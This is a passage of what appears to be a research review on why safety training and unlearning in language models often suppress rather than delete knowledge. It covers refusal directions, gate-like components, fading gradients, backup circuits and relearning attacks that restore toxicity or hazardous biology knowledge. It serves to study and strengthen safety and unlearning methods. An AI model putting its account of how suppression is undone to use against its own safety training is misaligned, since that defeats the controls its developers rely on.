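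As with the components behind refusal, widespread shifts in activations could still come from a few changed weights in an early layer. Comparing the weights directly only partly rules this out. Yang and colleagues found a cosine of 0.99 between each neuron's writing weights before and after DPO, but two vectors of equal length with that cosine still differ by 14 percent of their length. Some weights could therefore have contributed much more than others.

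By the arithmetic above, a small disruption probably would not bring the toxic text back, although Yang and colleagues also infer that suppression this thin must be fragile to small disruptions anywhere. Undoing 1 percent of the 77,824 shifts would remove only about 1 percent of the offset, which matters only if the offset was barely large enough. Lee and colleagues did restore toxicity by altering seven neurons, but they altered them a great deal. A spread-out change is more exposed to anything that pushes the running total back along the direction of the offset, because that counteracts all the shifts at once.

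### No weight directions reserved for safety

If safety training mainly installed a gate, the largest part of the resulting weight change might be specific to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its chat version and found the directions in which the two differed most. Then they fine-tuned the chat model, once on math problems and once on harmful answers, and measured how much of each new change lay along those directions.

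Harmful training overlapped with these directions no more than mathematics training did, though it should have overlapped more because it undoes safety training. For both, the overlap grew in proportion to the number of directions included, as it did with random directions.

The strongest directions did affect behaviour. When the researchers kept only the part of a new change that lay along them, the change from mathematics training improved the model's mathematics more than an equally large part along random directions did, and the change from harmful training made the model more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is generally sensitive to change in these directions. In the chat models, the largest overlap was between the mathematics change and the harmful one. The results were much the same for a model whose safety training consisted only of DPO.

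This is good evidence against a large, separate block of weight changes for safety, but weaker evidence against a small one. A gate with a norm of 1 inside a total change with a norm of 100 accounts for one ten-thousandth of the squared norm, so a search that starts from the largest directions would easily miss it. Even a low-rank safety update could share directions with ordinary learning.

Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the comparison on activations and found that harmful and harmless prompts occupied largely overlapping regions. This may still be compatible with the finding that a single direction controls refusal, because the comparison started from the directions along which activations vary most. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found the refusal direction among the tenth of directions with the least variation, where such a comparison could easily miss it.

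### Several refusal directions with nearly the same effect

Refusal is the hardest case for the distributed account, because one direction seems to control so much of it. But a chat model declines requests for many reasons besides danger, such as when a question lacks necessary information, asks for something the model can't do, or assumes the model has a body. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 such categories by averaging the activations on prompts the model should decline and subtracting the average for harmless prompts.

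In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Refusals based on safety or content policy formed one cluster, and refusals due to missing information or abilities formed another.

A cosine of 0.5 does not prove that the directions share a common core, even though it would be very high for two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Part of the similarity comes from the method, because most of the directions start from the same average for harmless prompts. If that average and the averages for two unrelated categories are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions that leave the harmless corner are then 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of exactly 0.5.

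The effects of the directions are better evidence for a common core. Joad and colleagues strengthened each of the 11 directions, and in most cases the models ended up refusing nearly every request, though the wording differed. One direction made the model point out that it wasn't human, and another produced short expressions of confusion. But at a strength where a model refuses almost everything, other differences between the directions are hard to detect.

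The researchers also analyzed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, which represents them using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A small set of features recurred across the categories, while a larger set appeared in only one or a few categories. Strengthening the features linked to refusal reproduced the general increase in refusals, while random sets of features had much weaker and less regular effects. This is reasonably good evidence for a shared core with category-specific additions.

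The core's effect on its own is less certain. A direction that mixed all 11 categories accounted for between 70 and 87 percent of the refusals of harmful prompts in the three models. That makes sense if the 11 directions share a core, since averaging them preserves it and shrinks unrelated parts by a factor of about 3.3. But in 26 of 33 cases, the direction for a single category accounted for less than 20 percent. Each of those directions should also contain the core, so either they are poor estimates of it or the model has other ways to produce a refusal.

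Recognising harm and refusing are also distinct inside a model. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the activations of three chat models at two points in the prompt. At the end of the user's request, the activations mainly reflected whether the request was harmful. At the end of the full prompt, after the formatting that precedes the reply, they mainly reflected whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

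Strengthening either the harm direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone can't show that the two do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each prompt asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". On harmless prompts, strengthening the harm direction moved the answers towards "Certainly", as though the model now judged the prompts dangerous, but strengthening the refusal direction mostly left the answers at "No". They also found that when further training made models accept harmful requests, the harm representation barely changed.

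These findings complicate the idea of a single refusal signal, but they don't favour the distributed account over the gate. Zhao and colleagues found something like both the shared feature and the gate. They also report that harm directions differ more between kinds of risk than refusal directions do, as one would expect if many recognisers fed one control. Joad and colleagues found more variety in refusal directions partly because their categories went well beyond risk.

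### A small trigger on top of a distributed cascade

Defenders of the gate can accept nearly all of this. One component could detect the forbidden request and many later ones could amplify its signal. Researchers who measured the later components would then find suppression spread across them, even though one component controlled it.

Siu and colleagues offer some support for a division of labour between attention and the feed-forward parts of a model. In the refusal mechanisms they studied, attention provided most of the signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The feed-forward parts contributed more diffusely, and some worked against refusal. Components outside the mechanism had almost no influence in a Gemma and a Phi model but clearly affected a Qwen and a Mistral model, which suggests extra redundancy in the Qwen and Mistral models.

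*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) looks for the trigger using 120 pairs of prompts for each model. Each pair matches a sensitive request (a politically censored topic or a harmful request) with a harmless one. The model's answer to the harmless prompt becomes much less probable when the prompt is the sensitive one, and this drop is the gap to explain. *Necessity* is the share of the gap that closes when one attention head, on the sensitive prompt, receives the activation it had on the harmless one. *Sufficiency* is the share that opens when the head, on the harmless prompt, receives the activation it had on the sensitive one. A trigger should score above zero on both.

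Frank found a candidate in the middle layers of each of three models. He then switched each one off and measured whether later heads contributed less to refusal.

| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The effects are real, since none of 10,000 randomised versions of the data in Qwen gave a joint score as high as the candidate's. Most of the later heads also depended on the candidate to some degree, which suggests an ordered cascade. This is more structure than one would expect if suppression were purely distributed.

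The effects are also small. Even in Gemma, swapping the candidate's activation left more than 90 percent of the gap in place. One later head in each model became stronger when the candidate was off. In a smaller test on Qwen, the later heads weakened by 10.5 percent on average, compared with 3.9 percent when Frank switched off random heads at a similar depth. Suppose a later head's contribution is *c·t* + *u*, where *t* is the trigger's signal, *c* is how strongly the head amplifies it and *u* is what the head picks up elsewhere. A drop of 10.5 percent then means that *u* makes up nearly nine tenths of the total, whereas *u* would be zero if the candidate worked like a light switch.

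The replies give the same impression. Human raters judged 33 of Phi-4-mini's replies under each condition. They counted 33 refusals from the unaltered model, 32 with the trigger candidate off, and 8 when Frank intervened on ten heads in several layers. In Gemma, an automated count found that even intervening on a larger group reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30.

Such tests may understate a gate's importance. Siu and colleagues warn that when one component is missing, others can compensate, so a trigger with a working backup would look unimportant. Frank also tested only ten of Qwen's 1,152 heads for necessity and sufficiency, so a stronger trigger may exist among the rest or in the feed-forward parts, which he examined less closely. But a gate with several backups in different layers would itself be fairly distributed.

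Frank also studied finished models, so we can't tell from this work how much of the cascade came from safety training. If training only connected a trigger to existing heads, the weight change could have been small and local even though the cascade is large. The mostly new refusal direction in OLMo-3 doesn't rule this out, because a new direction can come from existing heads that respond to a new signal.

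So far, the evidence supports a weak form of the gate view for refusal, in which an early component helps to start a response that many others sustain. There is no comparable sign of a trigger in toxicity training. Larger models may also depend less on any single component. Frank compared a smaller and a larger model in four families, and in every pair the most influential single head had less effect in the larger model.

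## The view that the learning signal stops before deletion is finished

Training can add a shared gate or many small shifts to a network, but stored knowledge could also survive because training stops changing the weights that hold it. Once something blocks the output, the gradients on those weights can fall to almost nothing while most of the knowledge is still in place. Deletion then fails for lack of a learning signal, even if it would have required only a small change.

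### A gate that is already there

The gate in the additive calculation started at zero and subtracted from the scores. Suppose instead that the network already has an open gate and that this gate multiplies. Such products are common in language models: the feed-forward layers in Llama models multiply two signals for each neuron, and attention multiplies whatever it brings in from other positions by a weight. The example below is again an invented illustration, not a published result. With a gate *g* and *k* copies of one piece of knowledge, the output is

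y = g·(a₁ + … + a_k)

Training has to bring *y* to zero, and the loss is *y*²/2. If *S* stands for the sum of the copies, the gradients are

gradient on the gate = y·S

gradient on each copy = y·g

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so that each weight changes at a rate equal to minus its gradient. The squares of the weights then change as follows:

rate of change of g² = 2g·(−y·S) = −2y²

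rate of change of a₁² + … + a_k² = 2·(a₁ + … + a_k)·(−y·g) = −2y²

Both lines use *g·S* = *y*. Because *g*² and the sum of the squared copies fall at the same rate, their difference stays constant throughout training.

That constant determines where training ends. With a gate of 1 and 100 copies of strength 1, the squared gate minus the sum of the squared copies is 1 − 100 = −99, and it must still be −99 at the end. The copies can't all reach zero, because *g*² would then have to be negative. Instead, the gate closes and the squared copies still add up to 99, which leaves each copy at √0.99, or about 0.995. The network with 25 addresses and 4 copies of each also has 100 copies of strength 1, so it ends in the same state if one gate of 1 multiplies all its scores and the loss adds up their squares.

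With a gate of 10 and copies of 0.1, the difference is 100 − 1 = 99, so the gate can't reach zero. The copies fall to zero, which fully deletes the knowledge, and the gate ends at √99, or about 9.95.

With a gate of 1 and copies of 0.1, both sides have a total squared weight of 1. The difference is zero, so gate and copies shrink together, ever more slowly. At a learning rate of 0.001, the output falls from 10 to 1 in about 45 steps, to 0.1 after about 500 and to 0.01 after about 5,000. If a developer stops when the output reaches 0.1, the gate and copies are still at a tenth of their original strength, and setting the gate back to 1 would restore a tenth of the original output. The loss is proportional to the fourth power of the gate, so it is very flat near zero. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025), a survey of networks without activation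 functions, warns that training can slow down so much on certain plateaus that it stops prematurely.

In each case, the side with the smaller total squared weight goes to zero. The square root of that total is the norm of the change needed to bring that side to zero, so the view that training favors the smallest change predicts the same result. In this model, the two views differ in their explanation of the endpoint, not in the endpoint itself.

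### How the signal dies

On this view, the reason is the gradient on each copy, *y·g*, which starts at 100 in the first network. When the gate has fallen to 0.1, the output is about 10 and the gradient on each copy is about 1. At a gate of 0.01, that gradient is about 0.01. It falls with the square of the gate, while the gradient on the gate itself falls only in proportion to the gate. Closing the gate therefore cuts off the learning signal to the copies long before it stops the gate from closing further.

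A different loss can keep the error from fading, but the copies still receive that error multiplied by *g*. In gradient ascent on the forget set with the usual language-model loss, for example, the output error for the correct word grows as the model gives that word a lower probability. That error doesn't reach the copies when the gate is closed. If training pushes the gate below zero, the gradient on the copies changes sign, and further training strengthens them.

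The gate can't close if permitted answers also have to pass through it, because training on the retain set keeps it open. The forbidden copies then continue to receive a gradient, and training deletes them. Forbidden knowledge can also weaken after its own output stops providing a learning signal, because training on permitted outputs can change it directly. In their small network, Samanta and colleagues found that losses on the other outputs could weaken a suppressed feature even when its own output had no loss, provided that the weights forming the internal representation were free to change.

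The argument also depends on the optimiser. Under sign descent, which roughly approximates Adam, a gradient of 0.01 moves a copy as far as a gradient of 100.

| Gate and copies at the start | Total squared weight of gate and of copies | End under gradient flow | End under sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1, copies 1 | 1 and 100 | gate 0, copies 0.995 | gate 0, copies 0 |
| Gate 1, copies 0.1 | 1 and 1 | both approach 0 together | gate 0.9, copies 0 |
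| Gate 10, copies 0.1 | 100 and 1 | gate 9.95, copies 0 | gate 9.9, copies 0 |

Under sign descent the copies disappear in all three networks, because no single copy is larger than the gate. Adam should fall between sign descent and plain gradient descent. When a gradient shrinks quickly, Adam still divides it by a running average that reflects the larger values of earlier steps, so its steps shrink too, though less than under plain gradient descent. Anyone who explains surviving knowledge by a fading gradient has to show that the gradient fades faster than the optimiser compensates for it.

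### What balance between layers implies

The constant difference is a special case of a general theorem. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* that, at every hidden unit of a network with linear or ReLU activations, the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights stays constant under gradient flow. This holds for any differentiable loss. The invented network is one such unit, with the copies as its incoming weights and the gate as its outgoing weight.

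The theorem generalizes the argument, but it also makes the network with 100 strong copies behind a weak gate look unusual. Training normally starts from small random weights, so the difference starts close to zero and should stay there. Du and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network whose layers each started with a total squared weight of about 0.1. After 10,000 steps each layer's total was about 43, yet the totals of neighbouring layers had never differed by more than 0.14. If a gate and the knowledge behind it grow together like this, they should resemble the balanced network, where both shrink and the knowledge ends up weakened.

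A lopsided pair would have to arise some other way. The gate might have been learned at a later stage of training than the knowledge, as the refusal direction in OLMo-3 mostly seems to have been, or the starting weights might have been unequal. The theorem also applies only to networks with activation functions such as ReLU, for which doubling the input doubles the output. The GeLU function in GPT-2 lacks this property. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, reduces the difference towards zero.

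Finite steps shrink the difference too. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Kwon et al., 2025) illustrates this with two weights whose product should be 5. Very small steps approximately conserve the difference between the squared weights. At a learning rate just below the point where training becomes unstable, the weights oscillate and the difference shrinks until the oscillation stops. At learning rates beyond that point, the oscillation continues and the difference falls to zero.

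For the multiplicative gate with equal copies, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − *k*·η²·*y*², where η is the learning rate. With a gate of 1 and 100 copies of 1, a learning rate of 0.0001 closes the gate in a single step and leaves each copy at 0.99 instead of 0.995, which hardly matters. At 0.0003, the gate overshoots zero and the output swings as far as 311, more than three times its original value. By the time training settles, the copies have fallen to about 0.2. In this example, a learning rate high enough to cause real deletion makes training very unstable, which few developers would tolerate in a model they wanted to keep.

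### Coefficients that change and vectors that stay

In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of a language model produce the effect of unlearning. They call a feed-forward neuron's activation its coefficient and its writing weights its value vector, where they believe facts are stored. The gradient on the value vector is proportional to the coefficient, so turning the neuron off also removes that gradient. The coefficient therefore corresponds to *g* and the value vector to the copies.

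Hong and colleagues chose ten well-known subjects, such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games, for each of two models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. For each subject, they took 6,000 passages from the model's pretraining data or a public replica of it, and unlearned the subject with two methods, DPO and a form of gradient ascent that also protects retained text. They then restored one ingredient of the original model at a time, in groups of five neighbouring layers, and asked questions about the subject. A recovery score measured how much of the gap between the unlearned model's output scores and the original's had closed, with 1 meaning that it had closed completely.

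| Restored ingredient | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, any layers | below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs alone, last layers | about 0.08 in LLaMA, 0.2 in OLMo |
| Coefficients alone, last three layers | 0.8 or above |

The attention and coefficient rows come from a stricter version of the experiment, in which restoring one ingredient could not change the others in later layers. In the looser version, restoring attention raised the score above 0.3 in one model and 0.4 in the other, mostly because it helped restore the coefficients.

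The value vectors either changed very little or changed in ways that didn't matter, as we would expect if the learning signal stopped early. But coefficients are activations, so restoring them doesn't show which weights training had changed to lower them. Restoring activations near the output also brings in everything the original model computed earlier, which should raise the score wherever the knowledge is stored. That can't fully explain the recovery, because restoring attention outputs at the same depth recovered far less.

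The more serious limit is that Hong and colleagues examined the models only after unlearning. If the learning signal fades, the value vectors should move at first and then stop. But a gate that is easy to learn would produce the same final state, and so would many small shifts that keep the neurons from activating. Hong and colleagues suggest that training changes the coefficients because this is the faster way to adapt, which is closer to the view that gradient descent favors a gate because it is easier to learn.

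### Switched off before they are erased

While developing MUDMAN, an unlearning method built to withstand relearning, Sondej, Yang and colleagues ran hundreds of small-scale experiments with many techniques (*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, 2025). Almost all of the techniques raised the loss on the forget set, but relearning usually restored the ability at once. They hypothesize that ordinary unlearning makes the responsible circuits dormant, so that backpropagation, which computes the gradients, no longer reaches them and further unlearning can't erase them. They did not trace individual circuits.

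One remedy is to reactivate the unwanted ability during unlearning. Sondej and colleagues regularly copy the model and train the copy, called the adversary, on the forget set so that the ability returns. They compute the unlearning gradient on the adversary, where the circuit behind the ability is active, and apply it to the main model, where the circuit is dormant. This is a form of meta-learning, since it prepares the model for training that an attacker might do later.

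The multiplicative gate shows why this could work. Suppose the main model's gate is at 0 and its copies are at 0.995. The gradient on the copies is zero, but training toward the old output still produces a gradient on the gate because the copies behind it are strong. The adversary therefore reopens its gate quickly. The gradient on its copies is then *y·g*, with *g* close to 1, and applying it to the main model weakens copies that the main model's own gradient could not change.

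Meta-learning did help, but less consistently than we would expect from this explanation. Removing it from MUDMAN clearly weakened the protection against relearning hazardous biology, as measured by a multiple-choice test, but made no significant difference in some experiments with Python coding ability. It didn't help at all when Sondej and colleagues tried to make models unlearn cruelty, and they suggest that such tendencies may be more "shallow" than skills and knowledge. The largest gains came from another component, which changes a weight only when the forget and retain gradients have the same sign. This component accounts for most of MUDMAN's advantage over TAR, an earlier method that already used meta-learning.

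The other remedy uses no adversary. Sondej and colleagues computed the forget gradients once, on the original model, and reused them throughout unlearning. This worked about as well as full meta-learning at first, but later the stored gradients seemed to become outdated. The invented network has the same problem in an extreme form. At the start, the gradient on the gate is 100 times the gradient on each copy. Following that fixed direction brings the gate to zero when the copies are still at 0.99, and by the time the copies reach zero, the gate is at −99. The stored gradient still identifies the copies, but it also keeps pushing on a gate that has already closed.

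Sondej and colleagues also observed directly that the gradient's norm shrank and progress slowed late in unlearning, so they rescaled the gradient to a constant norm. In a model with 14 million weights, the loss on Python code after relearning was 8.51 with this rescaling and 4.80 without it. A higher loss here means the model recovered less of the ability.

That is a large gain, but global rescaling can't reopen a closed gate. It multiplies all the gradients by the same number, so the copies still get the same small share of each step. Rescaling each module separately should do more for a part of the network that has lost its signal, but it gave a loss of 7.61, no better than global rescaling. This is slight evidence against the idea that the gradient had faded mainly in the dormant parts, though Sondej and colleagues note that separate rescaling may also amplify noise.

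Inactive neurons can also protect a model against relearning. Sondej and colleagues got their best results by changing the weights that determine whether feed-forward neurons activate. They suspect that this worked because no gradient reaches the weights on either side of an inactive neuron, so an attacker's training can't reactivate it. If so, the lack of gradient that prevents deletion would also prevent recovery. The two explanations are compatible only if networks contain different kinds of gates. A multiplicative gate still receives a gradient when it closes and can open again, whereas a ReLU neuron whose pre-activation is negative on every relevant input receives none. If a model relearns slowly, the knowledge may therefore still be stored behind a neuron that training can't reactivate.

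### Where the gradient goes

The learning signal can also fade along the length of a reply. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and fine-tuning adjusts its probabilities at each position. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that the gradients of both ordinary fine-tuning and DPO are small at late positions. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, the model already tends to continue it as one, so there is little left to correct. The first update barely changes the probabilities at late positions, so the next gradient there is small too. Safety training then changes mainly the opening words of a reply. The paper proposes raising the gradient at late positions. This is a clear case of a signal that stops early, but it concerns positions in the text rather than weights that store knowledge.

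Habbati and colleagues trained image classifiers to forget one class, which allows a direct look at how the gradient is spread over the layers. They started from the popular idea that unlearning works better when it changes only the weights with the largest forget gradients. The experiment compared three versions of the training, which changed the half of the weights with the largest gradients, a random half, or all of them. The starting network, loss, learning rate and amount of training were the same in all three, so any difference had to come from the choice of weights. They repeated the comparison for ten classes, with three random seeds each.

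The choice of weights made no difference. All three versions stopped naming the forgotten class. Habbati and colleagues then gave an attacker five example pictures of that class, and the attacker classified new pictures by how closely their internal activations matched those of the examples. On the CIFAR-10 image set, this recovered 93.2 percent of the forgotten class after training only the selected half of the weights, 93.9 percent after training the random half and 93.6 percent after training all of them. It recovered 41.5 percent in a network retrained without the class. This is stronger evidence that the knowledge survived than the linear readout, which picked out 92 percent of the class even in the retrained network.

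According to Habbati and colleagues, the versions tied because the forget gradient was concentrated in the late layers, so they all changed much the same part of the network.

The last two blocks of layers and the output layer received 92 percent of the forget gradient, but they also hold about 94 percent of the weights in a ResNet-18, the type of network in the experiment. The forget gradient was therefore no stronger per weight there than in the early layers, so the 92 percent figure is poor evidence that gradients from many pictures add up near the output. The gradient actually used in training, which came from giving the forgotten pictures random wrong labels, was more concentrated, with about 99 percent in the late layers. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the late layers' share was lower, at 81 percent for the forget gradient and 89 percent for the random-label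 gradient. The retain gradient was about as concentrated as the forget gradient on both image sets, so the pattern isn't specific to forgetting.

These measurements were also taken before the first unlearning step, so they show where the gradient acted at the start but not whether it faded before the class was deleted. A shortage of gradient at the start can't explain why the class survived, because forcing all the changes into the earlier layers stopped the network from naming the class but left it recoverable. To test whether the learning signal stops before deletion is finished, one would have to track the gradient on the weights that support the class until the network stops naming it.

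### What should happen if the signal stays alive

Unlearning can keep changing a model without making the removal robust, as Sondej and Yang (2025) report in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They unlearned hazardous facts about biology and computer security from Llama-3.1-8B, then trained the model on other facts of the same kind to check whether the unlearned ones came back. When they let unlearning continue past the point where it began to harm general performance, the probability of producing the hazardous answers kept falling, but resistance to relearning hardly improved. They conclude that unlearning was still proceeding and was "just not robust". The learning signal was therefore still present, whereas if a missing signal were what prevented deletion, further changes should have become rare once the behaviour had stopped.

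They argue that unlearning targets knowledge that is too general. A model can become less likely to answer "Paris" by forgetting what "capital" means, and later training on almost any related text restores that meaning. In a smaller Llama model, the update for unlearning the capital of France also weakened knowledge of the capital of Spain, 84 percent as strongly. Across 50 unlearning runs, relearning generally reversed only the unlearning that happened after the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1 percent.

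CIR, their remedy, finds the most common directions in the activations and gradients and removes them before computing each update, without using an adversary. On the biology facts, it lowered post-relearning accuracy 80 times as much as the best older method did, while doing a thirtieth of the damage to general performance. One of the researchers had already mentioned good results without meta-learning in the discussion below *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, an informal account of the work on MUDMAN. So robust unlearning doesn't require reactivating a dormant ability, at least for facts of this kind.

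But CIR may keep the learning signal going in another way. A shared gate has to depend on a feature that the forbidden texts have in common, and CIR removes common directions from the update. It works best when the researchers compute those directions from the forget set itself. Without them, the update can't easily strengthen a gate that covers the whole set, so the gate stays open and the gradient keeps reaching the weights specific to each fact. The cost view can also explain this result: CIR blocks the easier change, which is adding a gate, and leaves only the harder one, which is deleting the facts. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

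The two views predict different outcomes when every route stays available and something keeps renewing the signal. In the invented network with a gate of 1 and 100 copies of 1, holding the gate open at a learning rate of 0.001 shrinks the copies by 10 percent per step, bringing them below 1 percent of their original strength in fewer than 50 steps. The norm of that change is 10, ten times that of closing the gate, but its size does not slow it down. The view that the signal stops early therefore predicts that training will delete the knowledge if developers keep reawakening the ability and leave all the weights free to change. The view that training favors the smaller change predicts that each reawakening should lead to a stronger gate or a new one, for as long as a gate remains the smaller change, and that the copies should stay largely intact.

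## Whether spread-out storage makes deletion harder

Most of the examples so far have treated distributed storage as parallel copies that all feed the same output. The term can also cover *backups*, which contribute only when the usual route fails, and shared weights, which also serve abilities that the network has to keep. Training can delete parallel copies fairly easily and misses backups only in special cases, but shared weights are a serious obstacle.

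### Parallel copies shrink together

Every copy that contributes to an output receives that output's error signal. Suppose a fact is stored in copies of strength 1, with inputs of 1, no gate, and a loss of half the squared output. At a learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent takes about 4,600 steps to reduce a single copy to 1 percent of its strength. With 100 copies, as in the earlier network whose gate was held open, it takes only 44 steps because the output is 100 times as large, and so is the gradient on every copy. Sign descent takes 1,000 steps to reach zero with either 1 or 100 copies.

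This kind of redundancy doesn't slow deletion down or leave any copy intact. It raises the norm of the change that deletion requires, but it raises the norm of a subtracting gate even more, as the earlier formula showed. *Summing Up the Facts* found that several components independently push a model towards the right answer. This finding is therefore weak evidence that deletion is hard.

### Backups and the Hydra effect

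No gradient reaches a backup that is inactive on the training prompts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found what looked like backups in a Chinchilla language model with 7 billion weights. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. One layer at a time, they replaced the layer's output at the last position with its output from other prompts. They then measured how the score of the model's top answer changed and how much each later layer contributed to the change.

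When they disabled an attention layer this way, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, lowered it less. These two effects were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, causes these backups, but this model was trained without it.

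Only one of the two responses requires a second store of the fact. Suppose one component adds 10 to the score of an answer and a later one subtracts 7 in response, for a total of 3. If a researcher removes the first component, the second stops subtracting, and the score falls by 3 instead of 10. That looks like 7 points of repair, though no other part of the network has supplied the answer. The size of the response followed the size of the loss most closely at layer 23 of 32, where the fit explained 92 percent of the variance. Almost all of the response at that layer came from feed-forward layers that subtracted less.

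Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text rather than whole layers on factual prompts. They found incomplete repair in several model families. The amount varied widely from one word to the next and sometimes more than made up for the loss. Perhaps 30 percent of the repair came from rescaling and had nothing to do with stored knowledge. Transformers divide the running total of activations by its overall size before each layer uses it. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division magnifies everything that remains. Much of the rest came from small sets of neurons that subtracted less after the removal, and these sets differed between prompts. Rushing and Nanda warned that some apparent repair might be a side effect of forcing a network into a state that no real input produces.

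### Opposition that was there all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like repair is opposition that was active all along. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false, and in each model found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of removing this core, they changed its signal in steps, from full strength through zero to full reversal, using pairs of statements that differed only in the claim they made. A backup that switches on when the core fails should do little at first and then rise. A component that always opposes the core should change along a straight line:

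contribution = own part + slope × strength of the core's signal

The straight line fitted well. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two strengths in between, with a median error of 9 percent of each unit's range. Of 81 later neurons and directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights, with a negative slope, and 16 reinforced the core. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the response in the cases the researchers checked.

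The result shows that a response to damage is poor evidence of a dormant copy. It doesn't show that counterweights outnumber backups in general, because it covers one task and Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 units for having weights that promoted or suppressed words related to truth.

Counterweights are active before anything fails, so training can reach them. They may even make suppression easier. In an invented example, let a component write *x* = 10 towards an answer and let a counterweight subtract a fraction *c* = 0.7 of it:

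y = x·(1 − c) = 3

If the loss is *y*²/2, the gradient is 0.9 on *x* and −30 on *c*. Small steps of plain gradient descent therefore raise *c* almost to 1 and leave *x* above 9.99. Sign descent changes both by 0.3, which leaves *x* at 9.7. Both methods turn the existing counterweight into a gate and leave the knowledge behind it nearly intact.

### When a real backup survives training

The best-known candidate for a real backup is in GPT-2 small. In a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives somebody a drink, three attention heads help the model name Mary. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three lowers Mary's lead over John by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three and the eight together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each alone. When Gong and colleagues removed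 the main heads but held the likely backups at their original outputs, the lead fell sharply, so the backups had been compensating for the loss.

Ahmad and colleagues tested their straight-line rule on the same circuit. Seven of the ten heads they could influence followed it, and all seven were counterweights. The two findings are compatible because a head can slightly oppose an answer while the main heads work and support it once they fail, although such a head was never fully dormant.

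Gong and colleagues prove that in the intact network, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation as an irrelevant component, and that small changes to either can affect the output equally. Gradient descent would then leave the backup unchanged. In GPT-2 small, however, the best measure computed without removing the main heads used gradients, and it ranked the backups above other heads somewhat better than chance, scoring 0.665 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

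Even a dormant backup is out of reach only while the main route works. Let the main route have strength *m*, starting at 1, and let the backup supply a fraction *b* of whatever is missing:

y = m + b·(1 − m)

gradient on m = y·(1 − b)

gradient on b = y·(1 − m)

At first the main route is intact, and the gradient on *b* is zero. As training weakens that route, the backup becomes active, helps produce the forbidden answer and begins to receive a gradient.

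| Share of the loss that the backup restores | Steps until the output is a tenth of its original size |
|---|---|
| No backup | 2,300 |
| 70 percent | 3,000 |
| 99 percent | 6,400 |
| 100 percent | never |

These figures are for plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001. In the two middle rows, training eventually brings both routes almost to zero. A perfect backup stops deletion completely, because weakening either route alone has no effect on the output, so both gradients are zero. The repair researchers have measured is usually far from perfect, so this kind of backup should delay deletion without preventing it.

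A backup route can survive if training never activates it. A gate near the output keeps the backup inactive, because it blocks the answer while the main route keeps working. The gate would have protected the main route even without the backup, so the backup doesn't explain why the knowledge survives.

Other routes may stay inactive because the forget set doesn't contain prompts that activate them. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* found that models use different weights to recall the same fact in different tasks. In a related example, *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* found that unlearning capital cities in English had very little effect on the same knowledge in languages with other alphabets. A forget set with more languages and more kinds of question should reach many of these routes, though nobody can list every prompt that might activate one.

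Some knowledge may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the circuits that four models use to distinguish living from non-living things. After removing each circuit, the researchers repeated the search and found almost nothing that could replace it. The search could have missed a more diffuse backup.

### Weights shared with abilities worth keeping

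The gradient for deletion reaches shared weights, but the gradient from the retain set opposes it. Samanta and colleagues prove a limit on separating two overlapping features. Let features A and B have unit directions with cosine similarity ρ. The task is to find a linear edit of the activations that removes B and leaves A unchanged.

A's direction has one part along B, of length ρ, and one part at right angles to B, of length √(1 − ρ²). The edit sends everything along B to zero, so it has to restore the whole of A from the other part. It can do this only by stretching that part by a factor of

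1/√(1 − ρ²)

The stretch factor is 2.3 at a cosine of 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99, and any noise along the stretched part grows by the same factor. At a cosine of 1, the edit is impossible because nothing is left to stretch. If amplification is forbidden, an edit that completely removes B at a cosine of 0.99 must distort A by at least 86 percent of its length.

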